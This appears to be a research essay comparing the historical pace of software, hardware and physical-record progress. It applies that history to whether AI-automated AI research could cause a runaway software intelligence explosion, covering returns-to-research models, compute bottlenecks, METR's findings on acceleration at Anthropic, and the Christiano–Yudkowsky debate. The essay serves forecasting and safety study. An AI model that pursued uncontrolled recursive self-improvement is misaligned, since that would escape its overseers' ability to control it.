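Those who expect leads to stay short argue that ideas leak even when companies guard them carefully. The record mostly supports this view. Rybka's hidden code and OpenAI's secrecy about o1 each delayed rivals by less than a year. ChinaTalk's discussion, held when no open model came close to GPT-4, described research as increasingly closed and the gap between open and closed models as widening. Open models did take well over a year to match GPT-4, but they matched o1's preview in 130 days.

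Withholding a model has not brought a much longer lead so far. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. Zhipu AI could hardly have trained on much of Mythos Preview's output, so it probably reached this level in other ways. The delay was still useful because Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

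佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, recounts that American companies strengthened their defences against others training on their models' outputs, and that Chinese companies then released no flagship model for about two months. Some observers concluded that Chinese progress had depended on copying. The launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October is evidence against the strongest version of that claim, and Moonshot attributes the gains of the earlier K3 to its own design work. But one model can't settle the question, since a developer could have collected outputs before the defences improved.

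In at least one case, secrecy protected a method for much longer. IBM's cipher designers knew in 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Outside researchers did not publish it until around 1990. Few people outside governments worked on ciphers in the 1970s, and IBM had no product that would have revealed the method. AI companies, by contrast, sell access to their models, and their researchers often change employers.

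Those who expect longer leads think these conditions could change. Epoch AI points out that companies could keep their best models for themselves or a few customers, which would leave rivals with weaker outputs to learn from. The companies could also use those models to speed up their research. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed companies may be able to train continually on feedback from their users, which others can't download or easily imitate.

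The older cases provide little evidence about these possibilities, because a better chess engine or solver did little of the work of developing its successor. As Epoch AI argues, the richest companies also read their rivals' papers and hire their rivals' staff, so the spread of ideas need not close a gap that comes from computing power. If a company built a long lead with models it never released, comparisons of public models would not reveal it.

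## Whether research done by AI would change the pace

Research done by AI systems now makes progress at one leading company perhaps 1.7 times as fast. It is much less clear whether such gains will compound. That depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find and how much computing power research needs, and the history of solvers and chess engines is only a rough guide to both.

People wrote nearly all the software in that history. AI systems doing research could be far more numerous than human researchers, work faster and cost less, so the old rates of progress might no longer apply. Grace raised this objection to her own survey in 2013. She suggested studying how much improvement a given amount of research effort had brought, which would better indicate what happens when the effort changes. Others have since tried to measure this.

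### A model of the feedback loop

Most of these attempts use a law of growth that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for whole economies. Let S be the efficiency of some software and E the research input, such as the number of researchers. Then

growth rate of S = c × E^a × S^(−b)

where c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra researchers speed up progress at any moment, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better. Economists call the ratio a/b the returns to research, or r.

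If people do the research, efficiency (S) grows at a steady rate only when E^a × S^(−b) stays constant, where E is research input. S must then rise by a factor of 2^(a/b) each time E doubles, so efficiency doubles r = a/b times for every doubling of research input. If research input stops growing, progress slows down.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to S. Replacing E with S makes the growth rate proportional to S^(a−b). Each improvement therefore makes the next one come faster if r is above 1, because a is then larger than b, while progress gradually slows if r is below 1.

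*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, works through a case on each side of this threshold. It assumes that AI researchers don't get in one another's way (a = 1) and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. For each further doubling, total research to date has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), while the workforce doubles. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before.

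| | r = 0.7 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in total research needed per doubling | 2.69-fold | 1.26-fold |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 1.35 | 0.63 |
| Days for the second to fifth doublings | 41, 55, 74, 100 | 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

With r = 3, infinitely many doublings would take less than three months in total. This couldn't happen in practice, because r has to fall as software approaches physical limits. With r = 0.7, progress slows, but efficiency still improves about 30-fold in ten months.

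A value of r below 1 therefore doesn't rule out a burst of progress. If there were so many AI researchers that the first doubling took only three days, and r were 0.9, the first year would bring about 30 doublings. Eth and Davidson equate this to around five years of AI progress at the rate of early 2025.

### Estimates from older software

Most older software, such as SAT solvers, never did research to improve itself, but its history can still show how much extra effort each doubling of efficiency took. The most widely used estimates come from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), written for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

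| Software | Efficiency gain | Measure of research input | r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | 55% a year | Tests per day | 0.83 | About 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Doubling every 6.3 years | Authors of papers | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Image recognition, 2012–2022 | Doubling every 9 months | Authors of papers | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Doubling every 11 months | Authors of papers | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
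| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Doubling every 2 years | Authors of papers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

The interval for Stockfish is calculated from a standard error of 0.15. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, efficiency means the amount of practice a program needs, not the amount of computation.

Each doubling of efficiency requires total research input to grow 2.3-fold at Stockfish's r, but only 1.2-fold at the SAT solvers' r. The feedback loop would die out if AI research behaved like work on Stockfish, and accelerate sharply if it behaved like work on SAT solvers.

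Stockfish has by far the best data. Its developers test proposed changes by making versions of the engine play each other, and they publish how many tests they complete each day. Erdil and colleagues combined these counts with 255 measurements of the engine's strength, and found a statistically significant link between testing and progress. But the tests run on computers that volunteers lend, so the number of tests reflects computing power as well as the developers' own work.

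The estimate of r also depends on the method. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second would give an r of 2.4, almost three times the estimate in the table, but this method is valid only when inputs and outputs have both been growing steadily for a long time.

For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of improvement. They began with a very wide range of possible values for r, centred on 1, and narrowed it using that rate and the number of people publishing in the field. The estimate for SAT solvers is especially weak. The abstract of the first, flawed version of the Time Leap Challenge concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and Erdil and colleagues combined this with Moore's law to get a doubling time of two years. However, the challenge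 counted solved instances and did not measure speedups. Grace's competition data imply a doubling time of three years and four months. Dividing the growth rates then gives an r of about 2.5 instead of 4.2, which is still well above 1.

Counting authors is a rough way to measure effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give the example of residual connections, a component of most language models that drew heavily on work in computer vision. Counting only researchers who work on language models misses that work, but counting everyone who might have contributed would include many people whose work had nothing to do with language models.

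Even with good data, it can be hard to show that research effort matters at all. Erdil and colleagues also examined 66 years of US productivity growth and estimated an r of about 0.25. But productivity and the number of researchers had both risen so steadily that the data could not rule out the possibility that research effort had no influence.

Other researchers have nevertheless used these numbers. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a return of 1.25 for software, citing the Epoch AI work. Ho and Whitfill later added language models to the estimates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives their central values as 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI, all above the threshold. However, the intervals are wide, and Ho and Whitfill stress that the errors could go in either direction.

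### Forethought's forecast

Eth and Davidson considered the image recognition estimate of 1.4 the most relevant to modern AI. They adjusted it upward because improvements after the main stage of training might double r, and so might new capabilities that measures of efficiency miss. This gave them a best guess of 1 to 4.

Eth and Davidson also cited Sherry and Thompson's survey, in which the median algorithm family improved by 28 percent a year for problems with a billion items. Employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees had grown by roughly 7 percent a year, so r would be about 4. They warned that this calculation was especially uncertain. The choice of problem size alone could reverse its conclusion, because the survey's median rate gives an r of about 2 for a million items and just below 1 for a thousand.

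All these estimates come from periods when researchers had more computing power every year, so Eth and Davidson lowered their range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. They put the chance of an accelerating loop at 30 to 60 percent, assuming that AI can do all AI research, hardware stays fixed and nobody deliberately slows progress.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated a chance of about 60 percent that software improvements alone would bring more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about 20 percent that they would bring more than ten years. A reader objected that the paper's formal presentation could make guesses look like evidence. For example, half of the inputs to one important estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess.

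### Experiments need computing power

The most serious objection to the model is that AI researchers have to train AI systems to find out which ideas work, and if the hardware is fixed, a larger workforce has to share it.

Ho and Whitfill assume that effective research input is proportional to K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), where K is computing power for experiments and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent 2/3 is their estimate of the share of research spending that goes on computing. Under this assumption, doubling the number of AI researchers while K stays fixed raises effective research input by a factor of only 2^(1/3), or 26 percent. The value that has to exceed 1 is then r/3 rather than r, and even an r of 1.9 gives only 0.63.

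This formula still lets extra labour partly make up for a lack of computing power. If the two are stronger complements, so that neither is much use without the other, a huge number of AI researchers would quickly run out of useful experiments. If they are substitutes, researchers could make up for scarce experiments by thinking harder about each one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data don't settle the question. Computing power and labour came out as substitutes in their basic model, but as complements once they accounted for experiments having to grow along with the largest models.

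Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the bottleneck. More efficient algorithms let the same computers run more experiments. AI researchers could catch mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation.

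The record of training efficiency gives some reason to doubt that last suggestion. Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from changes whose benefit grows with scale. A researcher running only small experiments could have seen that the Transformer was better than the older design, but would have needed to test a range of sizes to see how quickly its lead grew. On fixed hardware, that lead would also have stopped growing. Eth and Davidson acknowledge the related possibility that researchers were picking easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and that these would run out if hardware stopped improving.

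### Steps that take time

Some research also has to happen in sequence. The growth law sets no limit on parallel work, so it implies that enough researchers could make progress almost instantly. Ho and Whitfill find this implausible because even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

Training a leading model can take months, which would delay each generation of AI researchers. Eth and Davidson argue that this would slow an acceleration without necessarily stopping it, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90 percent as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months, or into eight months if each took 75 percent as long. But developers would have to give up some improvement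 in the models to save this time.

Progress would also be limited if AI were good at only some kinds of research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect this to cause temporary "growth spurts". Suppose two necessary steps in training each use half of the computation, and AI researchers cut the computation for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls only to 50.5% of its original level, so training becomes just under twice as efficient. Further work on the improved step achieves almost nothing until the other step is improved too.

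For the same reason, it matters whether better software produces more AI researchers or more capable ones. Extra researchers help little with tasks that none of them can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes efficiency gains, which increase the amount of research labour a computer can supply, from capability gains, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do.

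### Algorithms that AI has written

AI systems have already contributed to algorithmic progress, including faster factoring programs, the attack on HAWK, and the proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Their work on programs that people already use is easier to compare with earlier progress.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, keeps a collection of programs and asks language models to propose changes to them. It runs each new version, scores the result automatically and builds on the best ones. One of its discoveries was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, 2 percent fewer than the 1969 record of 7 × 7 = 49, which comes from applying Strassen's method twice.

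The agent also sped up part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models, which reduced their total training time by 1 percent. Ho and colleagues estimate that training efficiency improves about threefold a year, and at that rate a 1 percent gain takes a little over three days. The gain was still useful to Google because training is expensive. It was one of many improvements that went into the models.

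SAT solvers allow a better comparison, because the competitions supply a new set of problems every year. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system that rewrites whole solvers with tens of thousands of lines of code, whereas AlphaEvolve worked on single files. SATLUTION started with five strong solvers from the 2024 competition. In each of 70 rounds, one AI model planned changes and another programmed them. The system then tested the new solver on the 2024 problems, using 800 computers, and checked its answers and proofs.

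Yu and colleagues then ran the system's best solvers on the 400 instances of the 2025 competition, which the system had not used. The top three solved 347, 345 and 344. The competition's winner and runner-up solved 334 and 331 on the same machines, slightly more than in the official results because the hardware was different.

A lead of 13 instances is somewhat more than people usually gain in a year. On the SAT Museum's 2022 set, which also has 400 instances, the best solvers gained an average of about eight a year between 2005 and 2022. They gained 31 in the best year and none in some years. The comparison is rough because the sets differ in difficulty. It also understates what the agents achieved, because they started from the 2024 solvers and had to match a year of human progress before they could take the lead.

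However, progress was fastest in the first five to ten rounds, when the agents could combine the strengths of the five original solvers. It then slowed, with no sign of runaway improvement. The agents also needed human guidance and consistently did worse without an initial set of rules written by people. The system had to discard about 24 versions that crashed, gave faulty results or became much slower.

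An earlier system, described in *SolSearch* (2025), made a smaller gain. It used a language model that repeatedly modified parts of a solver's code and kept what worked. It improved Z3, a program popular in software engineering, by 11 percent on a score that averages solving times and counts every failure as twice the time limit. For comparison, the best solving times in competitions fell by 19 percent a year in Grace's data.

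### How much faster research has become

The best evidence on AI research as a whole comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models and studies their effects. It published an investigation of Anthropic in November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It used an index that combines many test results into one score. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 they gained about 29.

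That makes progress 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that faster growth in training computation could not explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80 percent of the extra speed came from AI. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

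This estimate strongly affected forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that their group, the AI Futures Project, published in 2025. They now expect that by some point in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They wrote the update quickly and warn that it may contain modelling errors.

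Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares METR's findings with Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic will have reached it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that this might happen imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already reached the threshold.

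Research has sped up much less than programming. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that each Anthropic engineer added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In an April 2026 survey, the company's staff estimated on average that AI made them four times as productive. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) contrasts that survey with a METR study in which AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this result was too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

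In 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap outside AI companies. AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent. When code takes less time to write, other work such as reviewing and testing it can still delay releases.

According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR saw no bottleneck of this kind that would stop research at Anthropic from speeding up further. But a doubling of speed doesn't show that r is above 1, because in the growth model, adding many AI researchers speeds up progress at first whatever the value of r. Anthropic also used more computing power over time, so its record can't show what would happen on fixed hardware.

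Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop would have to be to sustain itself. They measured capability with an index from Epoch AI, on which a threefold gain in training efficiency is worth about seven points, and assumed an r of 1. Those seven points would have to roughly triple research productivity, a gain of about 15 percent per point. Between February 2025 and the middle of 2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Even if productivity rose fourfold over that period, as the staff survey suggested, the gain was only about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues published this calculation in September 2026, before METR's report, and expect the gain per point to increase as models take over more of the research.

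## Software, hardware and physical records compared

The average performance of most working software has improved almost as smoothly as the hardware it runs on. Performance on individual problems has jumped much more. Physical records such as the longest bridge have also jumped more, although researchers chose many of those records because they expected to find jumps.

The table lists the seven kinds of software, with separate rows for chess and Go. The last column shows whether the largest step affected individual problems, the average over many problems, or both.

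| Software | Quantity measured | Period | Algorithmic rate | Hardware rate | Largest step | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | Best solving times | 2007–2011 | 19% less time a year | About equal to software, 1999–2019 | Chaff (2001): 3 to 7 times as many instances solved as GRASP | Both |
| Linear programs and MILP | Running time | 2001–2020 | 9-fold and 50-fold in total | 20-fold in total | CPLEX 6.5 (1998): over tenfold, under 6 years of progress | Both |
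| Chess | Top rating | 1985–2007 | About 25 points a year | About 25 points a year | 2008: 4 years, about half from hardware | Average |
| Go | Strength in stones | 1980s–2015 | About half a stone a year | About half a stone a year | AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero: 5 to 14 years, depending on the scale | Average |
| Factoring | Digits in the record | From the early 1990s | 5.5 digits a year, including hardware | Not separable | Ten digits in 16 days (2026): under 6 years | Single numbers |
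| Cryptographic breaks | Steps in the best attack | 2011–2022 (SIKE) | None before the break | Half a bit a year | 85 bits, about 170 years of hardware progress | Every key of one scheme |
| Theory | Exponent of matrix multiplication | 1990–2026 | 0.0001 a year until August 2026 | Does not apply | 0.12 in autumn 2026, about 1,000 years | No running program |
| Language models | Computation for training | 2012–2023 | Threefold a year | 15–26% a year per dollar, 2011–2017 | Transformer: 7-fold, about 2 years | Average |

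Among programs that people were already using and improving, Go programs are the only strong candidates for a ten-year jump. The jumps of a century or more are in cryptography and theory, where researchers track the best known method for one precisely defined problem, so a single idea can change the whole record.

The last row measures the computation needed for training, while the solver rows measure the running of a finished program. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* also reports that the computation needed to run an image-recognition network at AlexNet's level fell 18-fold in five years. That is a halving about every 15 months, which is close to the rate for training.

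### How averages hide jumps

A hypothetical test set has 100 problems that each take 1,000 seconds to solve. Every year, programmers find a trick that cuts the time for ten more of them to one second and doesn't affect the others. The geometric mean of the solving times then falls by a factor of 1,000^(10/100), or about 2, each year. A chart of that mean shows steady halving for ten years, although each problem's solving time fell only once, by a factor of 1,000.

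Other summaries of the same data show different trends. The number of problems solved within 900 seconds rises by a steady ten a year. The total time for the whole set falls by only 10 percent in the first year but about 100-fold in the tenth, because a few slow problems make up most of the total until the end.

Averaging across problems smooths progress only if different ideas help different problems at different times. The CPLEX developers added many neglected techniques to version 6.5 at once, so the average jumped too. AlphaGo's networks helped in almost every game, so averaging across games would not have smoothed out their effect either.

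A user with only one problem to solve still experiences progress as a jump. An airline with a single scheduling model gains nothing from techniques that speed up only other people's models, and then one solver release may solve its own. Deadlines can also make smooth progress useful all at once. The next-day planning tool became usable only once its linear programs took minutes instead of more than a day, and its later speedup can hardly have mattered.

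### Computation per dollar

Hardware progress is usually measured by how much computation a dollar buys. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four attempts to measure this and finds that, in instructions per second, it has grown roughly tenfold every five years since the 1940s. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that growth was under 30 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80 percent a year from 1980 to 2001. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* describes a "fairly even" tenfold gain every four years over a quarter of a century, followed by slower growth from about 2011 to 2017, when a tenfold gain would have taken 10 to 16 years.

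These were changes of pace that lasted about a decade, not sudden jumps. At a rate of tenfold every four years, a jump equal to ten years of progress would have made computation about 300 times cheaper, which nobody could have missed. A smaller jump could go unnoticed. Grace (2017) tried to chart only the most recent years and found that a factor of about three, or two years of progress at the same rate, could get lost in the noise of the price data.

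The record before the 1940s is too poor to use. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* presents a consistent trend from 1900 to 2023, but AI Impacts calls the early growth ambiguous and small, and in Nordhaus's data it is negative.

On the same yearly scale, software progress had slightly larger jumps than hardware progress. On the SAT Museum's 2022 set, SAT solvers' best year added about as many solved instances as four average years, while some other years brought no gain. CPLEX 6.5 brought less than six average years' worth of progress. The largest software jumps therefore exceeded the largest hardware jumps by a few years' worth of progress, and noise in the price data may account for part of that difference.

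Hardware also arrives in jumps for anyone who replaces a computer only occasionally, as the Swedish chess testers did in 2008.

### Records for ships, bridges and weapons

AI Impacts' main study covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, most of them physical. The group started with around ninety suggestions of technologies in which progress might have jumped, gathered from questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty, and image searches for graphs with abrupt rises. It then looked for data, but left about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished. AI Impacts acknowledges that this selection leans heavily towards jumps.

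Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a century or more. In 12 trends, or 32 percent, a jump of a century or more also departed clearly from the earlier trend. On average, such jumps made up 14 percent of a trend's total progress. AI Impacts treats the 32 percent as a loose upper bound for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately reports a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guesses that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would make the share 8 percent.

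Ten events caused all the large, clear jumps. The sizes in the table come from AI Impacts, and the causes come mostly from *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020).

| Event | Record | Size in years | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a burst of pyramid building |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
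| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | New technology on a route that ships had served |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The same technology, after the first cable failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Wish to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft at last had the range |
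| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 | Valuable crossing, new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 | New source of energy, huge investment |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets at last had the range |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | New class of materials |

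Some of these sizes depend heavily on the trend that researchers fitted. The size of British warships had been growing at an increasing rate, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

A jump can also help in only a narrow range of cases. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. Galactic algorithms have the opposite limitation, since they would outperform other algorithms only on enormous inputs.

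Of the fields in the study, telecommunications is the most similar to computing hardware, and it progressed smoothly. The two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, were also smooth. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the image recognition trend, though that trend covered just two years of competitions. Grace notes that two AI trends are not very many.

### Why physical records jumped more

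Aircraft improved gradually for 16 years before 1919, but they could not compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were around four times as fast as the best liners. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could have made the crossing at its top speed, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. Missiles are a clearer example of this threshold effect, because a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight and so must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. Anyone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump in crossing speed.

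A new algorithm rarely faces such a barrier, because people can start using it for the problem sizes where it works better, as they did with the number field sieve. Cryptography is the exception, because a partly improved attack may still be useless in practice, so gradual progress may not show until an attack becomes practical.

Sudden spending has led to records in both software and physical technology. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, ran at a loss, and kept its size record for some forty years. AlphaGo moved computer Go development from individuals and small groups to a large company. Unlike the *Great Eastern*, AlphaGo succeeded and was soon copied.

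New knowledge is another shared cause. Physicists had thought their theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but then within two years they found a family of materials that exceeded that limit. The 2013 attacks on discrete logarithms similarly opened up a class of problems.

Physical records also jumped more because many of them measured something that nobody was mainly trying to improve. The Paris Gun's designers wanted range, and altitude was a by-product. AI Impacts classed 16 trends as "product features", such as a ship's size, and these averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, against 0.7 for the other 22. The six trends that measured something close to a product's purpose had only two such jumps between them, both of less than a century. Solving time and playing strength are measures of this kind, so their smoothness is less surprising, but six trends are a small sample.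 Grace leaves open whether direct effort makes jumps rarer.

A jump can also mark the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change of pace, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductivity had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, then began rising by 5.7 kelvin a year. In software, Go programs kept improving quickly after AlphaGo, but SAT solvers improved in smaller steps after Chaff.

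### Why algorithms and hardware improved at similar rates

The similar rates of software and hardware progress in Grace's survey, which puzzled Robin Hanson, are probably due in part to coincidence and selection. Nearly half of the algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson studied improved little or not at all, and a survey of fields known for their progress leaves most of those out. The rates also differ for language models, where a threefold gain a year means doubling five to eight times as often as computing per dollar did between 2011 and 2017, although that price series leaves out gains from cheaper, less precise arithmetic.

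Shared investment could explain some of the rest. A company that wants faster answers can pay for better programs or better machines, so growing demand for computing supports both. This explains only why both improve. Buyers will shift money to whichever offers more for the next dollar, but that doesn't make the two improve at the same rate.

In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, Hanson's preferred explanation was that faster hardware makes more ideas worth trying. He also considered that digital technologies may be easier to reason about, but many of them improve slowly. Better programming tools may drive both fields, or better algorithms may drive chip design, but neither explanation matched what he had heard from people in those fields.

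There is good evidence that some ideas need large computers. Knuth's clause-learning solver benefited greatly from a newer computer, while his backtracking solver did not. The Transformer's lead over older networks grows with the amount of computation. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that neural-network chess programs lose more strength on slow hardware than classical ones do. The type of hardware matters as well as its speed. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea may win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals, and that good ideas can at first look like failures. First-order methods for linear programming, which suit GPUs, may be an example.

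Hanson's explanation also predicts that algorithms that run in parallel would keep up their pace while others slowed down, because single processor cores were no longer getting much faster but chips with many cores kept improving. Progress since 2013 fits this only loosely. Machine learning, which is highly parallel, has improved fastest, but it has also attracted the most money. Stockfish kept improving quickly even though chess search is hard to spread over many cores. However, its developers test changes on many computers at once, so extra hardware could still have helped them find ideas.

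He concluded that governments should subsidise hardware research over algorithm research, and that self-improving algorithms were less likely to make huge gains by themselves. The best reply is that some very large gains did not need better hardware. The attack on SIKE would have run on a home computer from around 2000, and Gauss used a fast Fourier transform in 1805. Hardware seems to limit progress where researchers must run many experiments to see what works, as in machine learning, and much less where the advance is mathematical.

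### The dispute over the reference class

Participants in a series of online discussions in 2021 debated, among other things, whether any of this helps to predict AI. In an exchange with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano argued that big jumps are rare and become much rarer as a technology becomes important. In his view, a new invention starts small, and by the time it matters, many people are working on it, they have already made the easy improvements, and it behaves like an industry.

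In an online discussion of Grace's survey, one participant said that verifiable computation, which lets a computer prove that it did a calculation correctly, had improved by 20 orders of magnitude in three years. This apparent counterexample fits Christiano's view quite well, because hardly anyone depended on the technique at the time.

In the harder case of Go, Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's self-taught program was about five or six years ahead of the trend. He then calculated that it was about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. At 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in five, which put it 11 years ahead. After allowing for faster hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on roughly ten years. He thinks such a jump happens when a field moves from single programmers to a large laboratory, and cannot happen again in an industry that already spends heavily.

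Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects a much more abrupt transition, objected that people who like smooth graphs can always find industries that have them. World economic output is smooth because it adds up more small things than almost any other measure, so it can stay on trend while its parts jump. This is the averaging effect again, and he is right that a smooth total is weak evidence about the parts. He also suspected, mistakenly, that somebody had chosen handicap stones as a measure in hindsight to make AlphaGo look predictable. Grace had already used them in 2013.

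The AI Impacts study contains evidence for both sides. Although its researchers looked for jumps, 26 of their 38 trends had no large, clear one. The other 12 did, and nuclear weapons mattered from the first day.

More fundamentally, Yudkowsky argues that narrow skills are the wrong thing to measure. In his exchange with Christiano, he pointed out that humans differ from chimpanzees by a fairly small change in design, yet only humans build nuclear plants and spacecraft, which no record of a single skill would have predicted. He asked what the vertical axis on a graph of AI progress would even be. Christiano proposed the computation needed for each task, which is how researchers measure most of the software above. Yudkowsky replied that this would be interesting but not obviously relevant.

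He also warned that smooth changes can have abrupt effects. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons is some multiple of the one before. After 10,000 generations, a multiple of 0.999 leaves about one neutron in 22,000, while a multiple of 1.001 gives about 22,000 times as many as at the start. Research by AI has a similar threshold, where returns to research pass 1.

Christiano's best reply is that weaker systems come first. If one AI could improve itself explosively within a day, an earlier one could have done so within a month, and someone would have used it. Yudkowsky agrees that the weaker system would come first, but he thinks the gap between the two could be hours, while Christiano expects years. The history of solvers and chess engines can't show which of them is right.

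Rob Bensinger raised a different problem in a later exchange with Christiano and colleagues. Whether a vastly better algorithm for scientific reasoning exists is a fact about the world, and it is unclear how the modest effects of past innovations could be evidence about it. Those effects can't show that no such algorithm exists, but they do give some idea of how often people find a vastly better algorithm after years of hard work on a problem, and cryptography shows that it happens.

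Others object that SAT solving, factoring and linear optimisation are mature fields, where hundreds of specialists refine methods for narrow problems, and that a few people with a simple new design can achieve far more in a young field. Machine learning partly supports this. Epoch AI notes that two ideas account for most of the efficiency gain in one major study, though that gain took several years. SAT solving also made its largest jump when the field was young. The objection is weaker now that AI is no longer a small field, unless progress comes to depend on an approach that few people have tried.

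### Where software is the closer analogue

Software development resembles AI development more than shipbuilding or bridge-building does. Developers can test a change automatically, release it within days and copy it at almost no cost. As Eth and Davidson point out, physical manufacturing doesn't limit these improvements. Developers also work directly on the performance that testers measure, whereas many physical records were by-products of work with other aims. These features favour frequent, small improvements.

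In other respects AI is more like the physical cases. A leading model takes a large, expensive training run, so its builder can get far ahead by spending much more than anyone before, as the builder of the *Great Eastern* did. Its usefulness may also depend on reaching a threshold. An AI system that can do 95 percent of a job may still need a person working with it, much as an aircraft that could fly 95 percent of the way across the Atlantic was no use for the crossing.
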